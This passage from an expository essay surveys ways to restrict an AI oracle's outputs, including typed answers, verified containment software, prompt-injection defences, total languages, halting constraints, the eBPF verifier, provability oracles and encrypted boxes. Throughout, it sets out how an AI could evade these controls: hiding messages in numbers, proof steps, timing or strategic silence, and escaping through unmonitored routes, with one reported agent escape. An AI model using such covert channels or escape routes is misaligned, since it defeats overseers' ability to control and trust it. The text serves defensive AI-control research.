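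Lee and colleagues measured separately how much accuracy models lose from the mask and from being asked for a format at all. In six models with publicly available weights, the request alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 points for the mask. Having the model answer in ordinary prose and then reformat the answer significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two. Three recent commercial models lost almost no accuracy when asked for a format. But the accuracy of one of them, gpt-5.4-nano, fell by 59 points on mathematics when a mask restricted it to XML, another notation for records. It filled the answer field with placeholder text instead of doing the calculation.

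Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that the mask itself does no harm in a fair comparison. Fix the prompt, the format and the model's reasoning, and suppose the format permits the correct answer. If Z₁, …, Z_T are the total probabilities of the permitted tokens at each step of that answer, then

P_masked(correct) = P(correct) / (Z₁ × … × Z_T) ≥ P(correct),

since no Z is greater than 1. In their experiments masking matched or beat free output, with gains of up to 17.4% when the schema included a known fact about the answer, such as its having exactly four letters.

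The inequality is correct, but it leaves out what happens to wrong answers. Suppose the firm accepts only "Dock A" or "Bay 7", and "Bay 7" is right. The model begins with "Bay" 40% of the time and always continues with "7". It begins with "Dock" 60% of the time and then almost always writes "yard", which is invalid. Without a mask, the firm gets the right answer 40% of the time and an obviously invalid one nearly all the rest. With a mask, it still gets the right answer 40% of the time, but the other 60% of answers are "Dock A", so errors that software would have caught now look valid. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) identifies this as the main worry with models of fewer than three billion parameters. In Willard and Louf's own demonstration, GPT-2 was asked for the year of Noam Chomsky's birth, restricted to years beginning with 19, and answered 1952 instead of 1928.

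Masks can also slow down generation, depending on the software. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) reports that answers to maths problems took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long with constrained decoding. Geng and colleagues found that the fastest system they tested more than halved the time per token, because it fills in, without running the model, any text that the format already determines.

These experiments mostly used small or inexpensive models, but they suggest that typed answers need not be much less accurate if the model can reason first. That reasoning is free text, which the firm wanted to exclude, so the firm has to keep it inside the box and release only the typed record. Anyone who reads the reasoning to check the answer is receiving unrestricted text.

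### Proving the software around the AI

A valid record can still contain a harmful request. "Order 400 pallets" fits the schema whether or not the firm can pay for them, so the software that carries out requests needs its own rules. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, prove that such software follows its rules whatever the AI requests. They use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and represent the AI as a procedure with no contents. The verifier can assume only that the procedure returns some value of a type called Action. The proof must therefore cover every value of that type, including any that a hostile superintelligence would choose, and it doesn't depend on the AI's training or motives.

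Their main theorem relates two descriptions of the software, a simple model of how it should behave and a detailed account of how it operates. It has two premises:

1. The simple model keeps the policy for every possible sequence of actions.
2. Every step of the detailed system matches a step of the simple model in response to the same action, and if the simple step keeps the policy, so does the detailed one.

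The detailed system therefore keeps the policy at every step, whatever sequence of actions the AI chooses. For any run of the detailed system, we can use the second premise to build a matching run of the simple model, one step at a time. The first premise guarantees that the matching run keeps the policy, and the second then implies that the detailed run does too.

Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, a small framework for building AI agents. Their policy lets the agent read files only inside one folder, use only tools on an approved list, and take only a set number of steps. The software turns any other request into an event with no effect. The step limit directly restricts open-ended optimizers because it ends the agent's loop whatever the agent is pursuing, although an operator could restart it. A policy can also refer to past events, so the warehouse could cap total weekly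 spending as well as the size of each order. This helps prevent harm that builds up from many small, permitted actions. The AI can still search hard for the best permitted action, so this approach limits what an optimizer can affect but does not keep one out.

Moon and Varshney's theorem applies to a deployed system only if everything the AI can do to the outside world passes through the typed interface, an assumption they call *effect exclusivity*. A route like the package server through which OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026 would violate it. The proof also doesn't cover timing, side channels, hardware faults or operating system bugs, and Moon and Varshney recommend a sandbox as a second layer. The types must also be narrow. If one permitted action is "run this command", the guarantee does little to limit which commands the AI runs.

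The policy itself can be ineffective. Moon and Varshney had language models write the specifications and proofs. One specification never filled in a field that a safety rule was supposed to govern, so the rule held trivially and the specification passed all their checks.

The method does not check the content of text. A policy can require that an email go to a warehouse manager and contain at most 200 characters, but Moon and Varshney place truthfulness and manipulation outside the method's scope. The persuasive message to the manager would be allowed because both the action and the recipient are permitted.

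### Text as a program for a language model

Text is a larger problem when the receiver is a language model that can act. A conventional computer can mark part of its memory as data, and the processor will not run anything stored there. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) points out that agents built on language models have no such barrier, because the model chooses its next action based on everything in its input, including documents and web pages. In a *prompt injection*, someone plants instructions in a document so that an agent reading it will follow them. A calendar display only shows the oracle's 200-character title, but a scheduling agent with access to the firm's email and bank account may follow any instructions in it.

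CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates instructions from untrusted data outside the model. One language model receives only the user's request and writes a plan. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes this plan as code in a restricted form of Python. A second model reads the untrusted material but has no tools. Suppose a manager asks the agent to send the delivery schedule to the address in a supplier's latest message. The first model writes steps to find the message, extract the address and send the schedule. The second model extracts the address, and the program running the plan stores it with a label recording its source. Before sending the schedule, the program checks whether its policy allows it to go to an address from that source. Instructions hidden in the message can make the second model return the wrong address, but they can't add a step to the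 plan.

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all the prompt injections in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, with comparable task performance. Its planner has to write the plan before anyone has read the untrusted material, so the plan must cover whatever that material might contain. This is harder when the agent operates a whole computer. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that plans for such tasks averaged 41.1 tool calls, compared with 4.9 on AgentDojo. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal treatment of the same approach, found holes in CaMeL's defences. The paper's own agent could complete some classes of task only with weakened defences.

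Tasks are difficult when the next step depends on the content of the untrusted text. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the model that reads the text can pass only whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list to the model that acts. The paper compares agents with and without this limit on three tasks.

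| Task | Success with free text | Success with typed values | Successful attacks with free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping online | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% |
| Arranging a meeting | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% |
| Fixing a software bug | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% |

None of the attacks succeeded when answers were limited to typed values. The limit did not hurt performance where a few numbers captured what mattered, such as a reviewer's support for a product on a scale from 0 to 10. Bug fixing got worse because a list of suspicious files and line numbers leaves out details that are in the prose of the bug report. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can still mislead the agent with false values, for example by sending it to the wrong file.

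They also assume that numbers cannot convey instructions. This is reasonable when an outsider has planted a sentence in a review and the model reading it can at worst be fooled by it. The assumption is less secure when the model reporting the values is the system to be restricted, because a second copy of that model might find a message in the numbers it receives. In the bug-fixing design, each suspicious region consists of a file number, one of eight roles and two line numbers. For a project with 4,096 files of 1,024 lines each, a region can carry up to 35 bits, so ten regions can carry about as much as the 46-byte agent loop.

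### Formats that compute

Even a receiver with no language model can end up running its data as code, and some formats allow this by design. For instance, a spreadsheet treats a cell that begins with an equals sign as a formula, so a text field that was harmless in a database may run as a formula when somebody opens the exported file.

Other formats allow computation by accident. *Weird Machines, Exploitability, and Provable Unexploitability* (2017), by the security researcher Thomas Dullien, gives a theory of how this happens. A programmer designs software to move among certain intended states, but because of a bug, some input may push it into a state that corresponds to none of them. The software keeps applying its usual steps, though they were never meant for that state, and the rest of the input now controls what it does. Dullien calls the result a *weird machine*, with the input as its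 program.

In 2021, Project Zero, Google's team for studying security flaws, analysed an attack that had broken into iPhones with a file in an old format for compressing scanned pages. The format has no programming language, but it can combine parts of an image using simple logical operations. The attackers exploited a flaw in the decoding software to build a small working computer out of these operations, and it ran the next stage of the attack. The file could do this even though a schema could accurately have classed it as an image.

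Small types make such surprises easier to find. The firm can try all 744 combinations of day and hour on a copy of its calendar software before it connects the oracle, whereas adding a 200-character title would give it about 10³⁹⁵ titles to try with each combination. But testing each entry once is enough only if the software starts from the same state every time. If earlier entries can affect how it handles later ones, the number of sequences to test grows quickly, from 553,536 with two entries to over 400 million with three. The firm would then have to reset the software after each answer, or prove that it handles every sequence correctly.

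## Programs guaranteed to stop

A record of shelf numbers and dates cannot replace warehouse software, so the logistics firm may want to let its oracle write programs after all. As a compromise, it could accept only programs that are certain to stop. A *total program* finishes with a result on every input, and a *total language* allows only total programs. An open-ended optimizer has no fixed limit on its running time, so a total language seems like a direct way to exclude it. Rice's theorem does not rule out this approach, because the firm only has to check that a program has a permitted form.

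### Two ways to guarantee termination

The simplest method is to fix the number of repetitions before a loop begins. Meyer and Ritchie, in *The complexity of loop programs* (1967), described a language that does this with five instructions. Programs work on registers, each holding a whole number. Three of the instructions copy one register to another, add one to a register, and set a register to zero. The other two, LOOP and END, mark the start and end of a block to repeat. This program doubles the number in register X:

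```
LOOP X
  X = X + 1
END
```

If X is 5 at the start, the computer runs the middle line five times and X ends at 10. If the computer rechecked X before each pass, it would never finish, because X would keep growing. Meyer and Ritchie therefore specified that changes to X during the loop do not affect the number of passes. The language has no instruction for repeating something until a condition holds, so nobody can use it to write "keep ordering until the shelves are full".

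Meyer and Ritchie also proved a limit on how long these programs run. Let f₁(x) = 2x, and let each later function apply the one before it x times, starting from 1. Then f₂(x) = 2ˣ, and f₃(x) is a tower of x twos, each the exponent of the one below, so f₃(4) = 65,536. A program with k instructions and loops nested n deep runs for at most the number of steps given by applying fₙ k times to its largest input. They acknowledged that this limit helps little in practice, since a program that needed f₇(x) steps would still be running at the end of the Milky Way's lifetime for any input x larger than two.

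The second method restricts *recursion*, in which a function calls itself. Turner proposed in *Elementary Strong Functional Programming* (1995) that a function may call itself only on a smaller part of its input, and he returned to the approach in *Total Functional Programming* (2004). A function on lists may call itself on the list without its first item. A function on whole numbers may call itself on n − 1 when n is above zero, because n is defined as one more than n − 1. The data are finite, so the calls eventually reach an input with no smaller part and stop. Turner also required every built-in operation to return a result, so he set 0/0 to 0, and he banned a kind of self-referring data type that would make endless computation possible again.

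The rule looks only at the form of a program, so it rejects some programs that always stop. Here is a fast way to compute xⁿ, which Turner's rule rejects:

```
power(x, n):
  if n = 0, return 1
  if n is odd, return x · power(x·x, (n − 1)/2)
  otherwise, return power(x·x, n/2)
```

Repeated halving always reaches zero, but half of n is not one of the parts from which the rule considers n to be built. Turner's solution was to write n in binary and let the function work through the digits, starting with the last:

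```
power(x, digits):
  if no digits are left, return 1
  if the next digit is 1, return x · power(x·x, remaining digits)
  if the next digit is 0, return power(x·x, remaining digits)
```

The rule accepts this version, which does essentially the same multiplications.

Turner estimated from his own experience that about 80% of everyday algorithms already fit the rule, and conjectured that the rest could be rewritten to fit it without becoming slower. Quicksort, a standard sorting method, breaks the rule, but treesort follows it and makes exactly the same comparisons. But he found Euclid's method for the greatest common divisor hard to express naturally under the rule, and a program that lists the prime numbers needed a limit on the distance from one prime to the next.

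### What a total language gives up

No total language can express every total program. The standard example of a missing program is an evaluator for the language itself, meaning a program u that takes the code of any program and an input, and returns what that program would return. Ding and Zhang (2024), in *The Normalization Barrier Revisited*, give the short proof, which is known as a diagonal argument. Suppose that the language contains u. Then it also contains the program

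p(x) = u(x, x) + 1,

which runs the program with code x on its own code and adds one. Let c be the code of p. Running p on c gives p(c) = u(c, c) + 1. But u(c, c) is by definition whatever p returns on c, so p(c) = p(c) + 1, which is impossible. In an unrestricted language the same construction simply produces a program that runs forever on its own code. A total language doesn't allow that, so it cannot contain u.

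*Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier* (Brown and Palsberg, 2016) surprised many specialists by presenting a self-interpreter for F-omega, a total language with an elaborate type system. Brown and Palsberg represent programs as typed data, so the code for a function on numbers has a different type from the code for a function on lists. The diagonal program uses x both as a program's code and as that program's input, and the type checker need not accept this double use. The self-interpreter recovers a program from its representation, which is less than most people mean by an evaluator.

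*A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T* (Andrej Bauer, 2016) showed that Brown and Palsberg's definition is easy to satisfy in almost any total language that can represent numbers and pairs. Bauer admitted that his construction abused the definition. Ding and Zhang considered a more ordinary evaluator, which receives every program as the same kind of data, does its own type checking, and returns either a result or an error. Given a natural companion operation that joins a program's code to an input, the diagonal argument applies again, so F-omega cannot contain such an evaluator. The results are compatible because they concern different definitions.

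This loss hardly matters for the logistics firm. Turner pointed out that people can write an evaluator for a total language in a more powerful total language, and can write a compiler for a total language in the language itself.

A total language can also make programs much longer. In *On the Size of Machines* (1967), Manuel Blum proved that however large a gap we choose, by any computable rule, some function's shortest program in the total language is longer than an unrestricted program for it by more than that gap. A diagonal argument shows why. Suppose we list every program in the total language of up to a billion characters. On input n, an unrestricted program q runs the nth program on the list with input n and adds one to the result, or returns 0 if n is beyond the end of the list. q always stops because every program on the list does. It also differs from each of them on at least one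 input, so any program in the total language that computes the same function must be longer than a billion characters. But q needs only an evaluator for the total language and the number one billion, which might take a few thousand characters.

No program on the list computes the same function as q, since the nth program gives a different answer on input n. But the function has only finitely many answers other than 0, so a program in the total language could store them in a table. The shortest program in the total language that computes the function must therefore have more than a billion characters.

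### Running any program for a fixed number of steps

Despite these losses, a total language excludes very few powerful optimizers, because a total program can run any other program for a limited number of steps. In Turner's version of this technique, which he called a sledgehammer, the programmer adds an extra input, sets it to at least the number of steps required, and reduces it by one at each recursive call. The function then satisfies the rule because one of its inputs always shrinks.

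Meyer and Ritchie used the same idea in their LOOP language. To imitate a program, they gave each of its instructions a flag and placed all the instructions inside one loop that repeats T times. An instruction takes effect only if its flag is on, and it then sets the flag of whichever instruction should come next. The loop reproduces the original program's result as long as T exceeds that program's running time. They applied this to other LOOP programs, but it works equally well for programs that jump back and forth freely, because the flags can follow any order.

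McBride, in *Turing-Completeness Totally Free*, describes the counter as a tank of petrol. Each recursive call uses one unit, and the program returns either an answer or a report that it has run out. He uses this to dispute the common claim that total languages are fundamentally weaker than ordinary ones. A total language can describe what any program does, and how long the program can run depends on how much fuel the surrounding system supplies.

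If the oracle sets the counter to 10¹⁸, the program inside could run for about 32 years at a billion steps per second. The diagonal argument does not rule out an evaluator with a counter, because the evaluator may return "out of fuel". A program that runs the evaluator on itself and adds one to the result would use up the fuel simulating itself. Blum's result also matters less than it seems, because an unrestricted program that finishes within 10¹⁸ steps can be made total by adding an interpreter and a counter of fixed length. His program q is an exception because it has to run billion-character programs, some of which take more steps than any short total program could specify.

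An oracle does not even need a counter to write a planner. Suppose a warehouse robot has 10 possible actions at each moment, and a planner considers every sequence of 12. There are 10¹² sequences, so a computer that evaluates a million per second finishes in about 12 days. The planner fits Turner's rule easily:

```
best(state, 0)     = value of state
best(state, d + 1) = highest best(next(state, a), d) over the 10 actions a
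```

The rule would accept a planner that searches to a fixed depth, because each call reduces the remaining depth by one. It would reject a planner that searches to depth d and, if it finds nothing good enough, tries again at depth d + 1, because the depth grows with each call. The second planner is more worrying because it has no built-in stopping point, but the rule would accept it if the oracle added a counter that stopped it after 10¹⁸ calls.

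The language excludes endless searches within a single run, but whatever runs the program can start it again. If the warehouse runs the planner every night and lets it save its progress, the result may be an open-ended optimizer made of total programs. Similarly, one pass through a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, takes a fixed amount of computation and always stops. The 46-byte loop described earlier turns repeated passes into an agent with no stopping point.

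Turner wanted total languages to describe processes that never end, such as an operating system. He added *codata*, which are potentially infinite data, and required programs to produce each next piece in finite time. An operating system can then be written as a function from a stream of requests to a stream of responses. An agent can be written the same way, taking in observations and returning actions. A total language with codata can therefore express an agent that acts forever. A firm that wanted its programs to end would have to leave codata out.

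### The argument for a halting constraint

Some researchers want the AI system itself to be guaranteed to stop, whatever kind of output it produces. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), the journal version of their 2024 paper on undecidability, Melo, Máximo and colleagues argue that designers should build in this guarantee as a *halting constraint*. Since no algorithm can vet every AI system, they propose that designers build systems from components and operations they have proved safe. Their proposed output filter works only if the system finishes, and a loop around a model may never finish, even when every call to the model does. They conclude that the whole system should reach a final state within a limited number of steps.

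The worry about loops is convincing because a language model normally writes until it produces a token that marks the end of its answer, and nothing guarantees that it will produce one. Existing software handles this by cutting the model off after a fixed number of tokens. An agent runs the model inside another loop, and Melo and colleagues point out that this loop needs its own limit. They add that the software running some reasoning models now suppresses the end token and inserts "Wait" to make the model think longer.

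Melo and colleagues' proposals include a counter for the whole system and a hidden parameter inside the model that, after enough passes, forces it to produce only a final answer. If the surrounding software then kept inserting "Wait", the model would produce another end token each time. They count such a harmless cycle as a final state, provided the system can never leave it. They suggest allowing only about 32 final states, so that human specialists can examine each one.

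Guaranteed halting does not make all of a system's other properties decidable, so their conclusion is too strong on this point. For example, a program could take a number n, run some unrestricted program for n steps, and give a harmful answer if that program has finished or a harmless answer if it hasn't. This program always stops, but it gives a harmful answer for some n exactly when the unrestricted program eventually finishes. An algorithm that could always tell whether such a program is safe would therefore solve the halting problem. Meyer and Ritchie had already found a similar limit in 1967. They showed that no algorithm can always decide whether a LOOP program with loops nested three or more deep belongs to a faster class than its nesting suggests.

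The claim is correct if the inputs have a fixed size. Melo and colleagues note that if a model accepts L bits, someone could in principle try all 2ᴸ inputs and test each answer. They recognise that this may be impractical and suggest aiming for limits such as 2⁸⁰ steps. One computer running a billion steps per second would need about 38 million years to complete 2⁸⁰ steps. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10²⁵ possible five-token prompts, which is already more than 2⁸⁰.

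Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that restricting attention to finite machines does not remove the difficulty. The paper uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem, a result about the limits of deciding what holds in all finite structures, to rule out a perfect and practical safety check over all finite hardware configurations. A single machine of known size can still be tested exhaustively, but testing machines of every finite size would never end because there is no largest one.

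The journal version also proposes giving the AI a reason to stop. Its utility, the score it tries to maximize, would be

U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t),

where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a cost that rises with running time t. After some time T, the cost must exceed the reward for any state. For example, suppose that no reward exceeds 1,000 and the cost after t seconds is e^(0.01t). The cost overtakes the largest reward after about 691 seconds. If rewards could grow without limit, no single T would work, however steeply the cost rose.

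This proposal is weaker than a counter because it stops the AI only if the AI pursues the stated utility. Melo and colleagues are concerned that a trained model may pursue something else, so the proposal assumes much of their problem is already solved. It also penalizes only the running time that someone measures. An agent with 691 seconds left and access to a cloud server could use that time to start another program whose running time nobody measures. A mechanical counter has the same gap unless it covers every process the agent starts.

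A system can do a lot of harm and still stop on time. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that halting does not guarantee alignment, and describe halting as a starting point for further checks.

### Tighter limits

If requiring programs to stop eventually still permits almost every practical optimizer, the firm could allow only a smaller class of programs. The table compares four such classes.

| Class | What it excludes | What it still allows | What it costs |
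|---|---|---|---|
| Programs with an explicit budget, such as a million steps | Any longer search within one run | Comparing 100,000 five-action plans at 10 steps each | Someone has to choose the budget, and useful jobs may be cut short |
| Polynomial-time languages | Searches whose work grows exponentially with the input | Planning to a fixed depth, or improving a plan a little at a time | Programmers have to rewrite some algorithms, and the running time may still be long |
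| Small finite-state machines | Searches that need more memory than their few states provide | Reacting to events by fixed rules for as long as the machine is on | The number of states multiplies with each thing the machine has to remember |
| Small decision trees | Loops, and memory within the tree | Choosing an action after a few questions | Complicated decisions need enormous trees |

A step budget is the most direct of these because it limits the length of the run itself. It also avoids the main weakness of total languages, in which a short program can specify an astronomically long run. The right budget depends on how much each step can do, though. If one permitted step is a call to a capable AI model, 20 steps may be enough for a substantial plan.

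A program runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a constant times a fixed power of the input's length. In 1992, Stephen Bellantoni and Stephen Cook designed a language that guarantees this. In a LOOP program, the number of steps can grow exponentially when one loop repeatedly doubles a number and a second loop runs that many times. Bellantoni and Cook separated the values that may control a recursion from those that may not, and prevented the result of one recursion from controlling another.

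This excludes a planner that takes its depth as an input, since each extra step multiplies the work by 10. It still allows the planner that always looks 12 actions ahead, because the number of plans is fixed at 10¹² and any constant amount of work counts as polynomial time.

A *finite-state machine* has a fixed list of states and a table that gives the next state for each event. A warehouse door might use three states, "open", "closing" and "closed". A person or a program can check every state of a machine this small to see whether any sequence of events leads to a bad one. But a machine that has to remember which of 400 shelves are empty needs 2⁴⁰⁰ states, or about 10¹²⁰, which is too many to check one by one. Allowing that many states also means the restriction excludes very little, because an ordinary computer with finite memory is itself a finite-state machine.

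A *decision tree* is a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question, ending in a recommendation. A tree with at most 20 yes-or-no questions on any path to a recommendation cannot compare 10,000 picking routes each time it runs. Among these classes, small trees come closest to excluding embedded optimizers entirely. But somebody has to do the planning in advance, and a tree with 20 questions on every path has more than a million endpoints for people to check.

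Even a small tree can be part of an optimizer if its receiver supplies the loop and memory it lacks. In the operating plan described earlier, if a tree decided each week whether to keep or reverse the latest change, the warehouse as a whole would still be searching for higher throughput. Using the tree this way is safe only if someone also limits which changes the warehouse can make.

### The Linux kernel's program checker

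The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, already uses an automatic check of this kind. It can run small programs that users supply through a system called eBPF, which companies use to filter network traffic and measure performance. An endless loop inside the kernel could freeze the whole machine, so a *verifier* examines each program before the kernel runs it.

The verifier follows the possible paths through the program and records what each register might contain at each point. It rejects the program if any path could use memory improperly, or if it has to examine more than a million instructions in total. Until 2019, a program could have at most 4,096 instructions and no loops. Linux 5.2 raised the limit to a million for privileged users, and Linux 5.3 began to accept loops that the verifier could follow to their end. A loop that runs 10 instructions 1,000 times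 uses up roughly 10,000 of the million. The program's stack, which holds local values, is limited to 512 bytes.

These limits leave room for useful software, but programmers wanted longer loops. In 2022, Linux 5.17 added a built-in function called bpf_loop, which repeats a piece of code up to 8,388,608 times without requiring the verifier to follow every pass. The repeated code can call bpf_loop again, so two nested loops allow about 7 × 10¹³ passes, which would take around 20 hours at a billion passes per second. Three nested loops would take nearly 19,000 years. All of these programs are still guaranteed to stop, in the same sense as Meyer and Ritchie's.

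An eBPF program can also have a lasting influence without running for long. The kernel runs it again whenever a certain event occurs, such as the arrival of a network packet, and the program can keep data between runs in storage areas called maps. Since Linux 6.12, released in 2024, eBPF programs can decide which tasks the processor runs next. As a safeguard in addition to the verifier, a watchdog removes the eBPF scheduler and restores the standard one if a task that is ready to run waits too long.

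The verifier has also had bugs that let it accept unsafe programs. At the Pwn2Own hacking contest in 2020, Manfred Paul took control of a Linux machine from an ordinary user account by exploiting an error in how the verifier calculated the possible range of a number. The error let his program reach memory outside its permitted area. In 2023, Google researchers found another serious flaw, in the shortcut that lets the verifier skip a path when it has already checked a similar one. A program could hide unsafe steps on the skipped path and use them to read and change the kernel's memory.

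The verifier is difficult to get right partly because it is a program of some 20,000 lines that must analyze memory and arithmetic as well as termination. Linux developers responded by fixing the errors and restricting who can submit programs. Since Linux 5.16, released in January 2022, the kernel's default configuration has prevented ordinary users from loading eBPF programs. That precaution helps little with an oracle, because the firm would be giving privileged access to code whose author it has decided not to trust.

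## Output reduced to a checked proof

With a *provability oracle*, a person chooses a mathematical statement, the oracle writes a proof of it, and a proof checker outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't. The user sees only that digit, and nobody runs or reads the proof. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the design in *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, an imaginary conversation on Arbital, a website for explaining technical ideas. Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZF) is a system of axioms from which mathematicians can derive nearly all of ordinary mathematics.

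In the conversation, Alice proposes an AI that only answers questions, and Bob keeps finding ways for it to do harm.

| Alice's proposal | Bob's objection |
|---|---|
| The AI only answers questions | It will do only that if its goals are right, and "only answer questions" is hard to define formally |
| It sits in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with one radio link | The radio waves depend on the flow of electrons in its circuits, which it may learn to exploit |
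| It runs inside three layers of simulation and knows nothing about its hardware | It can manipulate the people who read its answers |
| Nobody tells it about people | It may deduce a great deal from its own code |
| It answers in a few bits | It can send information through the timing of its answers |
| The users control the timing | A few bits don't seem enough to be interesting |
| It says which of two policies would better protect the world from dangerous AI | Nobody can trust the answer, because the AI may be cooperating with future AIs and steering the world towards a hostile one |
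| It proves a theorem chosen in advance, a verifier outputs 0 or 1, and thermite then destroys the verifier | This might actually work, but it is useless |

In the last design, the user can trust a 1 without trusting the oracle, because the oracle can get a 1 only by supplying a valid proof, unless the checker has a bug. A 0 is much less informative, since the theorem may be false, unprovable in ZF, or too hard for the oracle, or the oracle may have withheld a proof. The user can also submit the theorem's negation, and a 1 for that would show that the theorem is false.

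The *free choice* that a restriction leaves an AI is how much it can still choose among the permitted outputs, measured in bits. If the oracle cannot prove the theorem, it has no free choice, because the verdict will be 0 whatever it does. If it can prove the theorem, it has one bit, since it can submit the proof or stay silent.

### Why nobody reads the proof

A mathematician would normally want to read the proof as well, but a valid proof can contain a message. Suppose the oracle writes a 10,000-line proof and adds the line N = N, where N is the 111-digit number whose binary digits encode the 46-byte agent loop described earlier. The checker accepts the line because it is true, and the proof now contains the loop.

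A program could delete every line that the conclusion doesn't depend on, but the oracle could then make the message part of the argument, for example by adding N to both sides of an equation and subtracting it fifty lines later. Even a proof with no wasted steps often has steps that could come in any order. The oracle can arrange ten such steps in about 3.6 million ways, which is enough to encode 21 bits. Rewriting every proof in a standard order would remove that option, but the oracle could still choose among different ways of proving the theorem.

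The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a similar warning in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010). He imagined a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture related to the distribution of prime numbers, that also encodes a threat and tricks its readers into giving the AI more influence. A checker that tests only validity would accept this proof. Withholding the text keeps the message from readers, but also anything they might have learned from the proof.

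### Rebuilding a solution from verdicts

Users can ask more questions to recover some of what they lose. According to a comment published with the Arbital conversation, the provability oracle is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to a good *SAT solver*, a program that looks for a way to satisfy a list of logical conditions. The same design therefore works for many practical problems whose solutions a computer can check.

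Suppose the logistics firm has four crates, weighing 3, 5, 6 and 9 tonnes, and wants to load a lorry with exactly 14 tonnes. It writes each possible load as four bits, with 1 for a crate it loads and 0 for one it leaves behind. The firm first asks for a solution that begins with 0. The oracle sends the checker 0101, which loads the 5-tonne and 9-tonne crates, and the checker reports 1. The firm then asks for a solution that begins with 00. There isn't one, so the verdict is 0 and the second bit must be 1. The firm then gets a 1 for 010 and a 0 for 0100, so the answer is 0101.

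In this way, a user who knows that an n-bit solution exists can find one with n questions. But 3, 5 and 6 also add up to 14, so 1110 is a second solution. If the oracle prefers 1110, it can stay silent when the firm asks for a solution that begins with 0. The firm will conclude that the first bit is 1, and its next three questions will lead it to 1110.

The oracle can do this however many solutions there are. It picks one solution, submits it whenever it fits the question, and otherwise submits nothing. If it can find N solutions, its choice among them can carry log₂ N bits, which is one bit for the lorry. A long theorem may have a huge number of valid proofs, so a user who rebuilds one of them bit by bit may get a proof that contains a message, just as if the oracle had supplied the whole proof at once.

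The oracle can't use silence to steer the user when only one solution exists. If the lorry has to carry exactly 15 tonnes, the only solution is to load the 6-tonne and 9-tonne crates, and the oracle can either help the firm find it or not. The firm can ask about both possible values of each bit. If a solution exists and both verdicts are 0, the oracle has either withheld it or failed to find it. An oracle that knows the solution can still choose when to go silent, and for a 1,000-bit solution the timing can convey about 10 bits of information. A machine that asked all the questions and reported only a complete solution or a failure would reduce this to one bit.

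Christiano's post describes a scheme meant to discourage an AI from staying silent, even when a problem has many solutions. He imagines each AI as a genie in a bottle that hates humanity but cares most about its own fate. The users put each question to a new genie. They release the genie harmlessly into another world if it supplies a valid proof, and destroy it if it doesn't. A filter accepts proofs for ten minutes and always reports exactly when the time is up, so the genie cannot send a message through its timing. The users ask for a proof of length 1, then length 2, and so on until one exists, and then recover the proof bit by bit. If no genie ever withholds a proof, the users get the shortest proof the genies can find, or the alphabetically first if there are several of that length. Christiano argued that the genies then have no influence over which proof the users get, although a typical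 solution to the problem might still be harmful.

This takes about two questions per bit, but he also outlined a method that would recover a proof a trillion bits long with about 80 questions. The users need about 40 questions to find the length, because each one can halve the range of possible lengths. They then add random conditions that are each satisfied by half of all possible proofs, such as "the sum of these randomly chosen bits is even". If there are N valid proofs, about N/2ᵏ of them satisfy k such conditions. The users need about 40 more questions to find a k that leaves only one. They can then let the whole proof through the filter, since no other message would pass. This version also depends on the genies not staying silent. If the genies withhold proofs during the second search, the users will stop adding conditions too early, and the last genie will have many proofs to choose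 from.

Several commenters objected that the genies might coordinate by all staying silent until the questions led to the first proof that contained a particular harmful message. Christiano replied that each silent genie would sacrifice itself and get nothing in return. He later added a note to the post saying that the scheme doesn't work at all. To fix it, someone would have to prove that a rational AI in the genie's position would take the reward. Christiano didn't know how to prove even that an AI would press its own reward button, since it might hold back for fear of being in a simulation. The incentives are therefore a weak defence, and the method is much safer for problems with a unique solution, where silence achieves little.

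### Cryptographic boxes

Limiting the verdict to one bit does not stop the oracle's hardware from giving off heat and radio waves. Christiano had addressed this in an earlier post, *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010), by proposing to run the AI under *fully homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. Craig Gentry had recently shown that this is possible if a certain problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) is too hard for computers to solve in practice.

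The scheme has four steps:

1. The users encrypt the AI's code and keep the secret key away from the computer that will run it.
2. The computer runs the encrypted code, which produces an encrypted answer.
3. The users delete the AI, and the computer tests the answer without decrypting it.
4. The users decrypt one bit, which says whether the answer passed. If it did, they can decrypt the answer too.

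The AI might try to send a signal by making the computer's circuits emit a certain pattern of radio waves. Under encryption, the circuits handle only scrambled data, and nobody without the key can efficiently distinguish a scrambled AI from a scrambled harmless program. If the AI could affect the outside world in a way that a computer could detect, the effect would reveal which program was running and so break the encryption. The safety of the box therefore depends on a mathematical assumption that cryptographers can study and on keeping the key secret. Christiano warned that computations using the key could leak it through radiation, and that the encryption methods known in 2010 were very inefficient.

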